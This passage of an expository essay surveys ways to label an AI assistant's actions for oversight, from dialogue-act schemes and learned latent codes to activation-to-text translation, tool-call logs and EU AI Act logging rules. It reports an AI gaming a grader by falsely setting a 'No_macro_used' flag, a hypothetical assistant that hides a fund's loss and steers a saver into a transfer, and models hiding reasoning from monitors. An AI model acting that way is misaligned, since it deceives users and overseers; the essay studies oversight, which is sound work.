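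Yu and Yu (2019), in *MIDAS*, reported that nobody had yet produced a large dataset labelled with the ISO scheme, probably because the scheme is complex and lacks clear guidance on using context. Their own scheme, the Machine Interaction Dialog Act Scheme, has 23 labels and is meant for people chatting with a machine. They had good reason to create a new scheme, because people give machines far more commands than they give each other, and a classifier trained on the Switchboard labels was right only 47% of the time on conversations with a chatbot.

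MIDAS allows up to two labels per utterance. If a chatbot asks what books a user has read, "I haven't read any" is a negative answer, while "I don't want to talk about books" is both a negative answer and a command to change the subject. When more than two labels fit, annotators keep the two most useful for deciding what the chatbot should say next. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.94 on 1,185 utterances, which is excellent, but it measures agreement on the labels most useful for choosing the chatbot's reply.

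### Forecasting quarrels on unfamiliar sites

An overseer can read a dialogue act label, dispute it and count how often it occurs. The label also means roughly the same thing in a conversation about pensions as in one about plumbing, so a pattern learned on one topic may hold on another.

*Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (Yuan, De Kock and Leckie, 2026) tests this portability on arguments between people online. Yuan and colleagues wanted to predict which civil discussions would turn hostile on Wikipedia editors' talk pages, a Reddit debating forum and GitHub, where programmers discuss code. A language model labelled each sentence in the training conversations with any of 51 acts, such as "criticising" or "agreeing". The researchers then trained forecasting models to predict both these labels and whether the conversation would turn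 hostile. The finished models read only the text, so new conversations don't need labels.

The table gives results for models trained on one site and tested on another. The score, averaged over training sets of several sizes, measures how well a model ranks discussions that turned hostile above those that stayed civil. A perfect score is 100. Random ranking scores 50 on Wikipedia and Reddit and about 23 on GitHub, where hostile discussions were rarer in the data.

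| Trained on, then tested on | Text only | Text with labels as a training aid | Forecast mainly from predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, GitHub | 41.2 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Reddit, GitHub | 41.9 | 48.4 | 53.1 |
| GitHub, Wikipedia | 61.5 | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| GitHub, Reddit | 53.9 | 57.6 | 56.0 |
| Wikipedia, Reddit | 59.7 | 62.5 | 59.9 |
| Reddit, Wikipedia | 66.4 | 67.1 | 65.3 |

The labels helped most when a model was transferred to GitHub, whose vocabulary differs most from that of the other two sites. Many of the words that precede a fight about politics won't appear in a dispute over a software patch, but people criticise and dismiss each other in both. The gain was small between Wikipedia and Reddit, and a model that relied mainly on the labels did no better than one that used only text, or slightly worse.

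The advantage also faded with more training data. On Reddit, the labels helped when the models trained on between 300 and 2,500 conversations, but a plain text model was slightly better with all 11,802. This fits Turgeman and Tirer's theorem about simpler data. An overseer would therefore do best to use labels alongside the transcript, especially when a product is new and few people have reported harm.

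### People who asked for the answer

Some harms don't show up in any single reply. For example, an assistant could gradually leave people less able to manage without it, even if every answer it gives is correct and polite. Labelling conversational moves and counting the labels is one way to look for such harms.

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people solve an endgame puzzle in Connect Four or Othello with an AI assistant available, then similar puzzles alone. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move each time, so the quality of its advice varied little, but the form of the advice depended on how people asked. Three language models labelled each message by majority vote, using a scheme of fourteen labels adapted from research on tutoring. A message could have several labels, and six of the fourteen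 occurred.

| Label | Example | Share of Othello messages | Kappa against a human coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think aloud | "I'm thinking c8" | 31% | 0.62 |
| Common ground question | "Is column 3 good?" | 38% | 0.73 |
| Solution request | "What should I do now?" | 28% | 0.94 |
| Conversational acknowledgment | "Thank you" | 17% | 0.75 |
| Knowledge deficit question | "Are there any threats on the board?" | 17% | 0.65 |
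| Metacomment | "I don't quite follow" | 10% | 0.47 |

These kappas come from 150 messages across both games. An earlier check on 60 Connect Four messages gave 0.93 for solution requests, 0.75 for thinking aloud and 0.56 for knowledge deficit questions. Only 8% of Connect Four messages were knowledge deficit questions, so the 0.56 is probably based on about five of them and deserves little weight.

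In Othello, people who thought aloud in a larger share of their messages did better on the later puzzles without the assistant (a correlation of +0.36), while people who requested solutions more often did worse (−0.22). When the assistant was available, requesting solutions correlated with better play (+0.38), and thinking aloud made no detectable difference. A company that judged its assistant only by how well people did while using it would conclude that users should request solutions more often.

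Li and colleagues call these associations. People who already pay close attention to the board may both think aloud and learn more, and the measures of prior skill were too weak to rule this out. On average, access to the assistant made no clear difference to later play. But those who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages finished the later games with 1.8 more discs, out of 64, than people who had never had an assistant. This is at least a reason to test whether encouraging people to explain their thinking would help them.

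Thinking aloud, the label most closely tied to later performance, was also among the hardest to apply. When the human coder relabelled 65 messages without seeing the earlier codes, kappa between the two passes was only 0.40 for thinking aloud, against 0.84 or more for every other label. "What now?" is easy to recognise as a request for the answer, but deciding whether "maybe c8?" expresses reasoning takes judgement. Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their model's labels with a person's. Kappa was 0.53 for the 51 acts and rose to 0.88 when they collapsed these into five broad classes. An overseer who keeps only the labels with high agreement may discard the informative ones. Random labelling errors usually weaken a correlation, so the true correlation between thinking aloud and later performance could be stronger than +0.36.

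### An honest adviser with the same labels

Critics usually object that dialogue acts describe what an utterance does in the conversation but leave out what it says and whether it is true. Comparing the savings conversation with one in which an honest adviser recommends the same fund shows how much this matters. The labels below follow DAMSL.

| Step | Savings assistant | Honest adviser | Label for both |
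|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about the saver's aims | Asks about the saver's aims | Info-request |
| 2 | Says the fund averaged 9% a year | Says the fund averaged 9% a year despite a 40% fall | Assert |
| 3 | "As you're behind on retirement, which growth fund suits you?" | "If it fell like that again, what would you do?" | Info-request |
| 4 | Says most people her age have switched | Says her present fund has never fallen that far | Assert |
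| 5 | Offers to move $10,000; she says "OK, I guess" | Offers to move $10,000; she says "Yes, go ahead" | Offer, then Accept |
| 6 | "Done, as you asked." | "I've moved the $10,000." | Assert |

The last column has the same labels in the same order for both conversations, so an overseer who counted them would get the same results. But the adviser told the saver about the fall and asked whether she could accept another fall, while the assistant did neither.

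This coding is cruder than dialogue-act schemes allow. The saver's "I guess" at step 5 could take the separate label that Jurafsky and colleagues had for "maybe", which their coders used 44 times, or an ISO qualifier that marks it as uncertain. Either would distinguish a reluctant customer from a willing one. An ISO annotator could also link the remark about her peers to the offer it motivates, which would show that the assistant was using the remark to sell. But the adviser's comparison of the two funds would get the same link, because honest advice also motivates offers.

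Step 3 is harder. Allen and Core told coders to mark a statement only when the speaker makes an explicit claim, which they tested by asking whether someone could coherently answer "That's not true." "Let's take the train from Dansville" gets no statement label because it only implies that Dansville has a train. The saver could certainly answer "That's not true, I'm not behind", so a coder might reasonably add "Assert" to the question. The other assumption, that some growth fund suits her, stays unmarked under the manual's rule.

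Both versions of step 2 get the same standard labels, but the theory behind the labels also allows for content. *HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) explains that a dialogue act has a communicative function and a semantic content, the things or claims it is about. Annotators have mostly recorded only the function. *The ISO Standard for Dialogue Act Annotation, Second Edition* (2020) introduces a plug-in mechanism that lets annotators attach content and accompanying emotions, or add act types for a particular application.

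Recording the content would not reveal the assistant's omission, since the 9% is correct. To capture the omission, someone would have to add an application-specific act such as "quotes a return without the worst loss". This is a good use of the mechanism, but the new label would not be comparable across topics.

### Whose view of the act

Annotators also need to know whose understanding of an utterance to record. DIT++'s *Annotation guidelines*, for a scheme that led to the ISO standard, tell them to mark what the speaker was trying to achieve. Yuan and colleagues instead asked their labelling model for the act listeners would perceive. In one heated exchange, someone writes "Yeah, you're right" and adds that the other person should of course be free to redefine their terms. This is literally agreement, but the model labelled it "disagreeing" and "criticising", which is surely how it came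 across.

The listener's view works badly for manipulation that depends on going unnoticed, though it works well for sarcasm, which the writer wants the reader to notice. If the saver takes step 4 for a helpful fact, a coder who records her view will label it as one. The speaker's view would avoid this, but coders would again have to decide what a language model intends, which they can't determine from a transcript. Coders could also label manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt, but these labels don't show whether the techniques change minds.

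### What users are trying to get done

Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, object that dialogue acts also miss people's goals. A scheme like DAMSL can identify a message as a question, but the person asking may want a fact, a summary, a piece of code or an opinion. Both the assistant and whoever checks its answers should handle each of these requests differently.

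A taxonomy from Google, based on 1,193 public conversations with AI systems, focuses on what the user is asking the system to do. It has six broad modes, divided into 14 strategies and 57 types of request. Four modes cover the task itself: seeking information, processing it, getting guidance or having something done, and creating content. The other two cover social talk and managing the conversation, for example by giving the assistant a persona or complaining about its last answer.

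One conversation begins with a user saying hello and mentioning being a master's student in educational technology, which Shelby and colleagues label as social etiquette followed by background information. The user then asks for recommended papers, asks whether any studies cover burnout among manufacturing workers, and asks what those studies suggest for future research. DAMSL would label all three as requests for information, but Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy records a move from finding literature to having the assistant analyse it. At that point the assistant admits that it can't read the full articles, so someone checking for invented findings would want to look there first.

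In the savings conversation, the saver wanted to know whether a growth fund would suit her, which the taxonomy classes as a request for an "evaluative judgment". She never requested "autonomous task completion", yet the conversation ended with a completed task. An overseer could search for conversations in which the user asked for advice and the assistant made a transaction. The honest adviser's conversation would also match, so a reviewer would still need to read the results to judge whether the assistant had done anything wrong.

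Shelby and colleagues label only the observable request, because people make the same request for different reasons. Someone who asks for the capital of France may want to know, or may be testing the system. This makes the labels easier to defend, although nobody has shown how consistently people apply them. The first author labelled the 294 conversations in the validation set and found a type for every one of the 1,247 user messages. But there were 57 types to choose from, including "uninterpretable", so this is weak evidence that a second person would have chosen the same ones.

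### Labelling the assistant's side

A larger gap for an overseer is that the taxonomy has no labels for what the AI does. Yu and Yu likewise designed MIDAS to help a machine understand its user. This emphasis made sense for older systems, which often chose a dialogue act first and then worded it, so the builders already knew the label of every move. Nigro and colleagues still build their robot this way. One model picks "question" or "acknowledgement", and a language model then writes the words. An ordinary chatbot produces text without choosing a label first, so someone has to work out afterwards what it did.

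In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) rated 14,637 chatbot replies in a dataset from a university course, where the existing dialogue-act labels covered only the students. The five-step scale ran from no real help to a complete solution. The chatbot, which had no instructions about how to teach, solved the task outright in 55% of replies and explained how to do it in another 40%. Hints and prompts to think were rare. The automatic rater tended to label solutions as explanations, so the true share of solutions is probably higher.

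People agreed closely when rating replies on this scale (kappa 0.90), but adding a student's average level of help to predictions of exam scores explained only one or two percentage points more of the variation, which could easily be chance. This isn't good evidence that the level of help is harmless. Because 95% of replies fell into two neighbouring categories, students barely differed in the level of help they received, which makes any effect hard to detect.

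Li and colleagues' first scheme for labelling the assistant's replies had a label called "direct instruction", which applied to 99.1% of them in Connect Four. They split it into four finer labels: describing the board, giving a reason that holds only for that position, tracing a sequence of moves and stating a general principle. Naming the best move already had a separate label. In Othello, people whose assistant more often named the best move did worse later (−0.24), and those whose assistant more often described the board did better (+0.23). The second result needs caution because the models' labels for board descriptions agreed only moderately with a person's (0.51), and because the researchers had recorded a prediction, before relabelling the replies, that board descriptions would not predict later performance.

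A single label for users' messages could also cover different kinds of message. Li and colleagues used software to group the "think aloud" messages in Othello by the kind of reply each tended to draw, without specifying the groups in advance. In one group, people named a move and asked whether it was good. In another, they asked why something had happened or what would follow from a move. Compared with other messages that expressed reasoning, the odds that the assistant would simply supply the best move were nearly seven times as high after the first kind and about a quarter as high after the second.

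## Actions as codes learned by a model

Li and colleagues used software only to subdivide an existing label. Some researchers go further and let a model learn all its units of action from data. The model learns a fixed set of latent actions, each represented by a code, and assigns one code at each step of a text. The set is called a codebook. In principle, the codes can capture distinctions that no labelling manual contains.

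The method comes from robotics. There are many videos of people and robots at work, but few include a record of the robot's motor commands. A model can compare an earlier frame with a later one and infer what kind of movement happened between them, and engineers can use that inference in place of the missing command. Conversation has a similar gap, since there is a vast amount of text but hardly any of it is labeled with what each part does.

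### How a model learns the codes

*Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* applies the method to assistants that talk with people about images. The researchers, from Wuhan University and Alibaba, started from existing Qwen2.5-VL models and built three parts on each.

| Part | What it receives | What it produces | Role in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
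| Inverse dynamics model | The text so far and the next token | A code | None |
| World model | The text so far and a code | The next token | Frozen |
| Policy | The text so far | A code | Training changes it |

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "The fund averaged 9% a year, but it once fell 40%", and the model has reached the comma. (Treat each word as one token for simplicity.) The inverse dynamics model receives the text through the next word, "but", and picks one of 128 codes. It is "inverse" because it works backwards from a result to the action that would produce it. The world model then predicts the next word from only this code and the text up to the comma. Training adjusts both models and the codebook to improve the prediction.

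The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, aₜ)

averaged over the training texts. Here xₜ is the token at position t, aₜ is the code that the inverse dynamics model picked there, and p is the probability that the world model gave to the token that really came next. If the world model gave every token a probability of 1, the loss would be zero.

The code is the only way for information about the next token to reach the world model, and one code out of 128 carries at most 7 bits. Training therefore favours codes that supply information that the context doesn't. After "9% a", the word "year" is almost certain, so the code hardly matters. After the comma, the sentence might mention the 40% fall or say that the fund could help the saver catch up, so a code that distinguishes these continuations lowers the loss.

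The inverse dynamics model needs the next token to infer a code, but in a live conversation that token hasn't been written yet. The researchers therefore train a policy to predict the inverse dynamics model's code from the text so far, with a loss of the same form, −Σ log π(aₜ | x₁, …, xₜ), where π is the probability the policy gives to the code aₜ. To write a reply, the policy picks a code and the world model turns it into a token, and they repeat this until the reply is finished.

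The last training stage is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes several replies to the same prompt, another model scores them, and training makes the codes that produced the higher-scoring replies more likely. The world model stays frozen, so this stage can only change which codes the policy picks.

The codes depend heavily on the data they are learned from. Most text has no image attached, so the researchers trained an extra component to estimate the internal representation the model would have produced if the text had come with an image. When they left out the text-only data and learned the codes from captioned images, illustrated news and Wikipedia pages alone, scores fell most on unfamiliar characters and situations. An overseer who learns codes from one company's support chats should likewise expect them to work less well on another company's chats.

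### Two hundred codes in one reply

The researchers used two tasks to compare this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which treats each token as an action. In one task, the assistant commented on an image in the voice of a given character. In the other, it tailored its answers to a description of the user. A judge model rated each reply and a reference reply from 1 to 10, and the final score was the ratio of the two ratings.

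Training on codes scored about 0.04 higher on that ratio on average (0.89 against 0.85), and it scored higher in 29 of 32 comparisons. The average gain was 0.056 for the smaller of two models and only 0.024 for the larger, so it may be smaller still in the much larger models that companies deploy. The judge had also supplied the rewards during training, under the same instructions. Both methods had this advantage, but the comparison may partly show which of them is better at finding responses that the judge scores highly.

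The codes also made the assistant try more varied replies during training. In one setting, the average similarity between replies to the same prompt was about 0.80 with codes and 0.93 with tokens (reported as the inverse, diversity scores of 1.248 and 1.079). Variety helps because reinforcement learning can reward a good reply only if the assistant produces it.

Using learned codes as actions makes the choice smaller. The models have a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so picking one token is a choice of about 17.2 bits (log₂ 152,000). Replies in these tasks average around 200 tokens.

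| | Options at each token | Bits per token | Bits per 200-token reply | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tokens | 152,000 | 17.2 | About 3,440 | About 10¹⁰³⁶ |
| Choosing codes | 128 | 7 | 1,400 | About 10⁴²¹ |

These figures are upper limits. An ordinary model already gives nearly all of the 152,000 tokens a negligible probability at each step, so its choice of token carries well under 17.2 bits.

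The policy picks a code at every token, so the number of choices does not shrink, and an overseer who counted latent actions would in effect be counting tokens. A "latent action" in this system is therefore very different from a conversational move. The offer "Shall I move the $10,000?" would take roughly a dozen codes, none of which stands for the offer itself, and the same offer worded as "Say the word and I'll switch you over" would take a different series.

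These codes also show that a coding scheme can keep all the information and still be useless to a reader. When the assistant writes a reply, the world model always outputs its most likely token given the code, so anyone with the prompt, the codes and the world model can regenerate the reply exactly. For a monitor that has all three, the loss from coding described earlier, I(H;T | f(T)), is zero. But a person given a list of 200 numbers could not tell whether the assistant had mentioned the 40% fall.

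### One code for a whole utterance

Earlier researchers learned codes on a scale much closer to a dialogue act. In *Unsupervised Discrete Sentence Representation Learning for Interpretable Neural Dialog Generation*, Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi (2018) used the small neural networks of the time to give each utterance a single code. The codes they asked people to interpret each had three digits from 1 to 5, which allows 125 combinations. "How are you?" might become 1-4-2.

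One version of the model was trained to rebuild an utterance from its code, and the other to predict the utterances before and after it. The training task affects which utterances count as the same action. "Can I get a restaurant" and "I am looking for a restaurant" appear in the same places in a conversation, so the version that predicts the surrounding utterances would tend to group them, while the version that rebuilds the words might separate them.

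In both versions, the network that assigned the code saw only the utterance. Zhao and colleagues reasoned that if a code meant different things in different contexts, nobody could work out its meaning from the utterances that shared it. The token codes have this weakness. Both the inverse dynamics model and the world model receive the whole context, so code 17 could stand for "but" after one sentence and "Tuesday" after another without raising the loss. Codebook size also made little difference to average scores, which were 0.896 with 64 codes, 0.893 with 128 and 0.897 with 256. If the 128 codes stood for 128 kinds of conduct, halving their number should have lowered the score.

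Zhao and colleagues then tested whether people could name the codes, using conversations about navigation, weather and scheduling. Two experts looked at five random utterances from each code and chose a name that fit as many as possible. Crowd workers saw the name with five different utterances from the same code, along with some that didn't belong, and selected the ones that matched. They selected 71.3% of the utterances when the model had learned the codes by reconstructing an utterance's words, and 74.9% when it had learned them by predicting the surrounding utterances. Agreement between workers was moderate, with kappas of 0.52 and 0.48.

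This is a good test, and the result is respectable for codes that no human designed. But it makes the codes look somewhat better than they are, because the instructions encouraged broad names, which are easy to match. One code was named "requests", and its examples included "how about other coffee?" and "11 am please". An overseer would need something much narrower than "requests" to find a pushy sales offer. Even with these broad names, about a quarter of utterances didn't fit.

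The codes only partly matched the human annotators' labels. Zhao and colleagues measured the match with a score that reaches 1 when every code contains utterances from a single human-labeled class. Against the Switchboard dialogue acts, the codes that rebuilt words scored 0.48 and the others scored 0.33. On a set of everyday conversations labeled with five broad acts, the codes that rebuilt words scored lower than the others, at 0.18 against 0.34. These scores could mean that the codes failed or that they follow real patterns the human labels miss, and the score doesn't show which.

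### Patterns nobody listed

That second possibility is the best reason for an overseer to want learned codes. Extra dialogue-act labels and Singh's metacommitments could catch the missing 40% only if someone had foreseen that kind of omission.

A learned code might capture the omission even if nobody had thought of omission as a kind of action. Suppose that, across thousands of chats about the growth fund, customers often ask about the 40% fall when an adviser mentions it and mostly move on when the adviser leaves it out. A model that has to predict the next utterance from a code will then do better if it gives the two versions of step 2 different codes.

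The same reasoning applies to habits that have no human precedent. An assistant trained on millions of conversations may develop a new way of influencing people. Human labellers would code it as "inform" or "ask", because those are the labels they have. A trained model can also apply learned codes to a large archive without any human labelling.

This works better when the pattern is common. With only 125 codes for everything people say, a model will use them for distinctions that come up often, and disclosing a fund's losses may not be one. Even if the omission had its own code, that would show only that two groups of utterances differ, not that anything was wrong. A person would still have to read examples from each group to learn that one leaves out a loss. Even so, reading twenty conversations from each code is a better way for an overseer to find unfamiliar harm than reading the same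 total number at random, provided the codes reflect real differences between utterances.

### Codes without names

The token codes don't currently offer even this much. The researchers who trained them list a lack of interpretability among the method's limitations and say it is unclear how the codes relate to behaviour that people would recognise.

This matters for accountability as well as for research. If the saver complains, a company can tell her that its assistant made an offer and she accepted it, but telling her that the assistant chose code 17 and then code 94 would explain nothing. A regulator can't forbid code 17 either. Each code also starts as a random list of numbers, so code 17 in one version of a product may be unrelated to code 17 in the next. A count of harmful codes kept over several years would lose its meaning each time the company retrained them.

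The problem is worse for planners that choose a continuous vector instead of a code, because their actions may all be different. It is milder for steering methods that start with a named move, such as flattery, and then look for the activity that goes with it.

Still, researchers could fix the problem of missing names by running the test that Zhao and colleagues designed on any new set of codes, keeping those that people can name reliably and discarding the rest. The codes may also have left out the act that matters, which is harder to fix.

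### The robot's gripper

In *ELA*, Hsu and Stone (2026) ran into this difficulty with a robot arm. Their system learns household tasks, such as putting a bag of food on a plate or stacking bowls, from a few robot recordings that include the commands and a larger number of videos that don't. As with the token codes, an inverse dynamics model infers a latent action from what comes next, here by comparing two video frames.

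Moving the arm changes a large part of the picture, so the latent actions capture it well. Opening or closing the gripper determines whether the robot picks up the bowl or passes over it, but changes only a small patch of the picture. Hsu and Stone found it "difficult to recover reliably from image observations alone". They removed the gripper from the latent actions and trained a separate output on recorded gripper commands. This output couldn't learn from videos without recorded commands, because it needed the commands as labels.

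This is only an analogy for conversation. The gripper is hard to see, whereas the saver's transfer appears in the transcript as a complete command. But in both cases the model is trained to predict what comes next, and that objective gives no extra weight to getting the consequential parts right.

One decisive word can have little effect on the training loss for a 200-token reply. Suppose the world model gives each correct token a probability of 90%. A second version gives only 1% to one decisive word, perhaps the "not" in "this is not guaranteed", which adds log₂(0.90/0.01), or about 6.5 bits, to its loss. If the second version also gives each of the other 199 tokens a probability of just over 92%, the two versions have the same total loss.

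Hsu and Stone's solution may apply to overseeing an AI better than the problem they were solving does. They gave the decisive act its own labelled channel, and an overseer can do the same for a transfer by recording tool calls separately from the conversation. This doesn't help with step 2, because leaving something out doesn't require a tool call.

Hsu and Stone's results also bear on how to learn codes. They tested their system on five real tasks, with ten labelled robot recordings and 40 videos of people for each, and it succeeded in 70% of attempts. A standard method that used only the labelled recordings succeeded in 48%. Three existing sets of latent actions, each learned from over a million recordings, led to success rates of 8%, 26% and 27%. Hsu and Stone's system learned the latent actions, the policy and the translation into robot commands together, so the few labelled recordings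 helped determine what the latent actions captured.

For someone overseeing an assistant, this suggests including a small number of conversations that people have marked as harmful in the data while the model learns its codes, rather than using only unlabelled chat and hoping the codes capture harm. Talk is very different from moving a bowl, so the idea needs to be tested on conversations. It also loses part of the original advantage, because people must recognise a harm before they can mark it.

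### Translating internal activity into text

A different reply to the objection about names is that nobody needs to name codes if a machine can describe in plain English what is happening inside the model. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to turn these lists into text at Anthropic, using two modified copies of the model under study. One copy writes a description of an activation. The other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

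‖h − r(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the description and r(z) is the rebuilt activation. The arrangement resembles the version of Zhao and colleagues' system that rebuilt utterances, with a passage of English where they had a three-digit code.

The descriptions captured between 60% and 80% of the variation in the activations. The formula doesn't require them to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept them readable mainly by first training the two copies on ordinary summaries of text. They also checked whether the copies were passing hidden information, such as through the order of bullet points. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French made little difference to how well the second copy could rebuild the activation, which is reassuring.

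In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway, and added a line to its program setting a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Descriptions of the model's activations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, but the model wrote nothing about this. A dialogue-act coder would probably have labelled the line as a statement, and a log of tool calls would have shown a program with an extra variable.

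In step 2 of the savings conversation, the assistant's activations might contain some trace of the missing 40%. If the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a large loss while the assistant was writing about the 9%, an overseer would have some evidence that the assistant had the fact available and left it out. That evidence would distinguish a knowing omission from ignorance, which none of the codes or labels so far can do.

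The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often right than specific ones, and that claims which recurred over neighbouring tokens were more often right than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training, even as the descriptions became more informative in other ways. In the savings conversation, a description that mentions a past crash could be an error of this kind, because a crash is a plausible detail for a passage about a growth fund.

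The researchers could measure these errors by comparing the descriptions with the text that the model had read. No such check exists for a claim that the model is hiding something, so they tested instead whether the descriptions changed when they should. To study whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested, they took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any of those tokens showed such awareness. Flags were more common on tests than on real use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This is decent evidence that the descriptions track something real across many transcripts, but weaker evidence that they do so in any one transcript.

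The method flags a transcript if the description of any one of 50 tokens shows awareness, which again raises the question of units. If descriptions wrongly showed awareness at one token in a thousand, and the errors were independent, the method would flag about 5% of innocent transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). In the real-use sample from Claude Code, it flagged two of 50 transcripts, and both were conversations about designing tests. These mistakes were subtler than random errors, because the descriptions had the right theme but led to the wrong conclusion.

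Translation describes the model's state at one token in its context, so it doesn't name the learned codes either. An overseer could gather the descriptions from every token at which the policy chose code 17 and see whether people find a common theme. They won't find one if the code means "but" in one place and "Tuesday" in another.

Anthropic is nevertheless relying on this approach more. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, built from components people can understand, but now puts more weight on research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading what models write may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI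 has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now monitors its deployed models with systems based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The descriptions seem better suited to suggesting where to look. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model fixing on the idea that the user's real first language was Russian, well before it wrote any Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore searched the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with replies still in the original language. Anyone who could read the faulty data could check it, even if the descriptions contained errors.

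## Actions as logged tool calls

A tool call leaves evidence outside the model, whereas nobody can directly check a description of the model's internal activity. When an assistant sends an email or moves money, separate software carries out the command and can record what the command was and whether it worked. An agent's action log is the stored record of its tool calls and their results.

Treating each logged tool call as an action avoids some of the problems that other units cause. The software only runs calls written in a fixed format, so nobody has to decide where one call ends and the next begins. Two people who count the transfers in a log will get the same number, but two people counting instances of "thinking aloud" can't be expected to agree. A call is also complete before it takes effect, so software can hold it back. Some of the harms that are hardest to undo, such as deleted databases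 and leaked passwords, happen through tool calls.

### What a log contains

Claude Code can export its logs to a company's own monitoring software, and Anthropic documents each kind of entry. The main ones are:

- A user prompt, with its time and length.
- An assistant response, with its time and length. This covers the assistant's prose but not its reasoning or its tool calls.
- A permission decision, which shows whether a call could go ahead and whether a setting, a script or a person decided this.
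- A tool result, with the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and the size of its input and output.
- A request to the model, with the model's name, the cost and the number of tokens.

An identifier links these entries to the prompt that triggered them. The export leaves out the wording of prompts and responses and the details of what each tool call did, unless a company chooses to include them.

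If the savings assistant kept records in this format, steps 5 and 6 would produce the entries below, which omit the requests to the model.

| Step | Entry | Default content | With the text switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Assistant response | Time, length | The offer to move $10,000 |
| 5 | User prompt | Time, length (11 characters) | "OK, I guess" |
| 5 | Permission decision | Allowed by a setting | No change |
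| 5 | Tool result | Transfer tool, success, duration, sizes | Also the amount and destination |
| 6 | Assistant response | Time, length (19 characters) | "Done, as you asked." |

Under the default settings, an overseer would learn that the transfer tool ran successfully after the saver typed 11 characters, but would not see the amount, the destination or the offer. Even with the details switched on, the export truncates each value in a tool's input at 512 characters, so it would include only the beginning of a long email that an assistant sent.

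Anthropic added a log entry for the assistant's prose responses only in mid-2026, according to its release notes (Anthropic, 2026). Companies that already collected the text of prompts began to receive responses too when they upgraded, unless they opted out.

Claude Code keeps a fuller record in transcript files on the user's own computer. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, which documents an open-source tool for collecting these files, found that they hold prompts, prose, tool inputs and tool results almost in full, but usually not the model's reasoning. Claude Code deletes the files after a while. On the one developer's machine that the project measured, 330 of the 345 sessions in the prompt history no longer had a transcript.

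An overseer also can't assume that a person typed every prompt in the machine's records. In one session, 36 of 65 prompts came from a person. The other 29 were automatic notifications, for example that a background task had finished. Counting them as user instructions would nearly double the true figure.

Companies have decent reasons to log less. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on the records that AI agents leave, warns that rich logs can expose workers' actions, passwords and private files to developers and auditors who don't need them. It recommends limits on who can see a log and for how long, and a way to extract the minimum evidence needed for a dispute. These recommendations are sensible, but someone has to decide in advance what a dispute might be about. A company that expected complaints about wrong amounts would record the $10,000 figure and might well discard the conversation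 that led to it.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act will require AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring it once it is on the market, and helping the organisations that use it to monitor its operation.

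Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. The article doesn't list the events that all other high-risk systems must log, so two providers could log quite different things and both argue that they comply. A separate rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

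None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, they start on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By that update, they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

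The logging duty probably wouldn't apply to the savings assistant anyway, because investment advice isn't on the list of sensitive uses. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) adds that the rules don't automatically cover a development tool used to make another product, which would leave out much of what Claude Code does.

The Act also treats logging and human oversight as separate duties. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, and a log alone doesn't satisfy that. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can technically comply with the logging rule and still be useless for oversight if overseers can't establish the facts they need from it. For the savings assistant, one such fact might be whether the saver authorised the transfer.

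*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out an odd consequence of the delay. The Act's right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, but the logs that could support an explanation won't be compulsory until at least 16 months later.

Even a complete list of an agent's steps may not settle which one caused a decision. Mahale shows this with an invented agent that takes four steps, two of which have no effect on the outcome. Of the steps that matter, a retrieval returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. A later tool call copies the retrieved value nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is

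y = ½r + ½c

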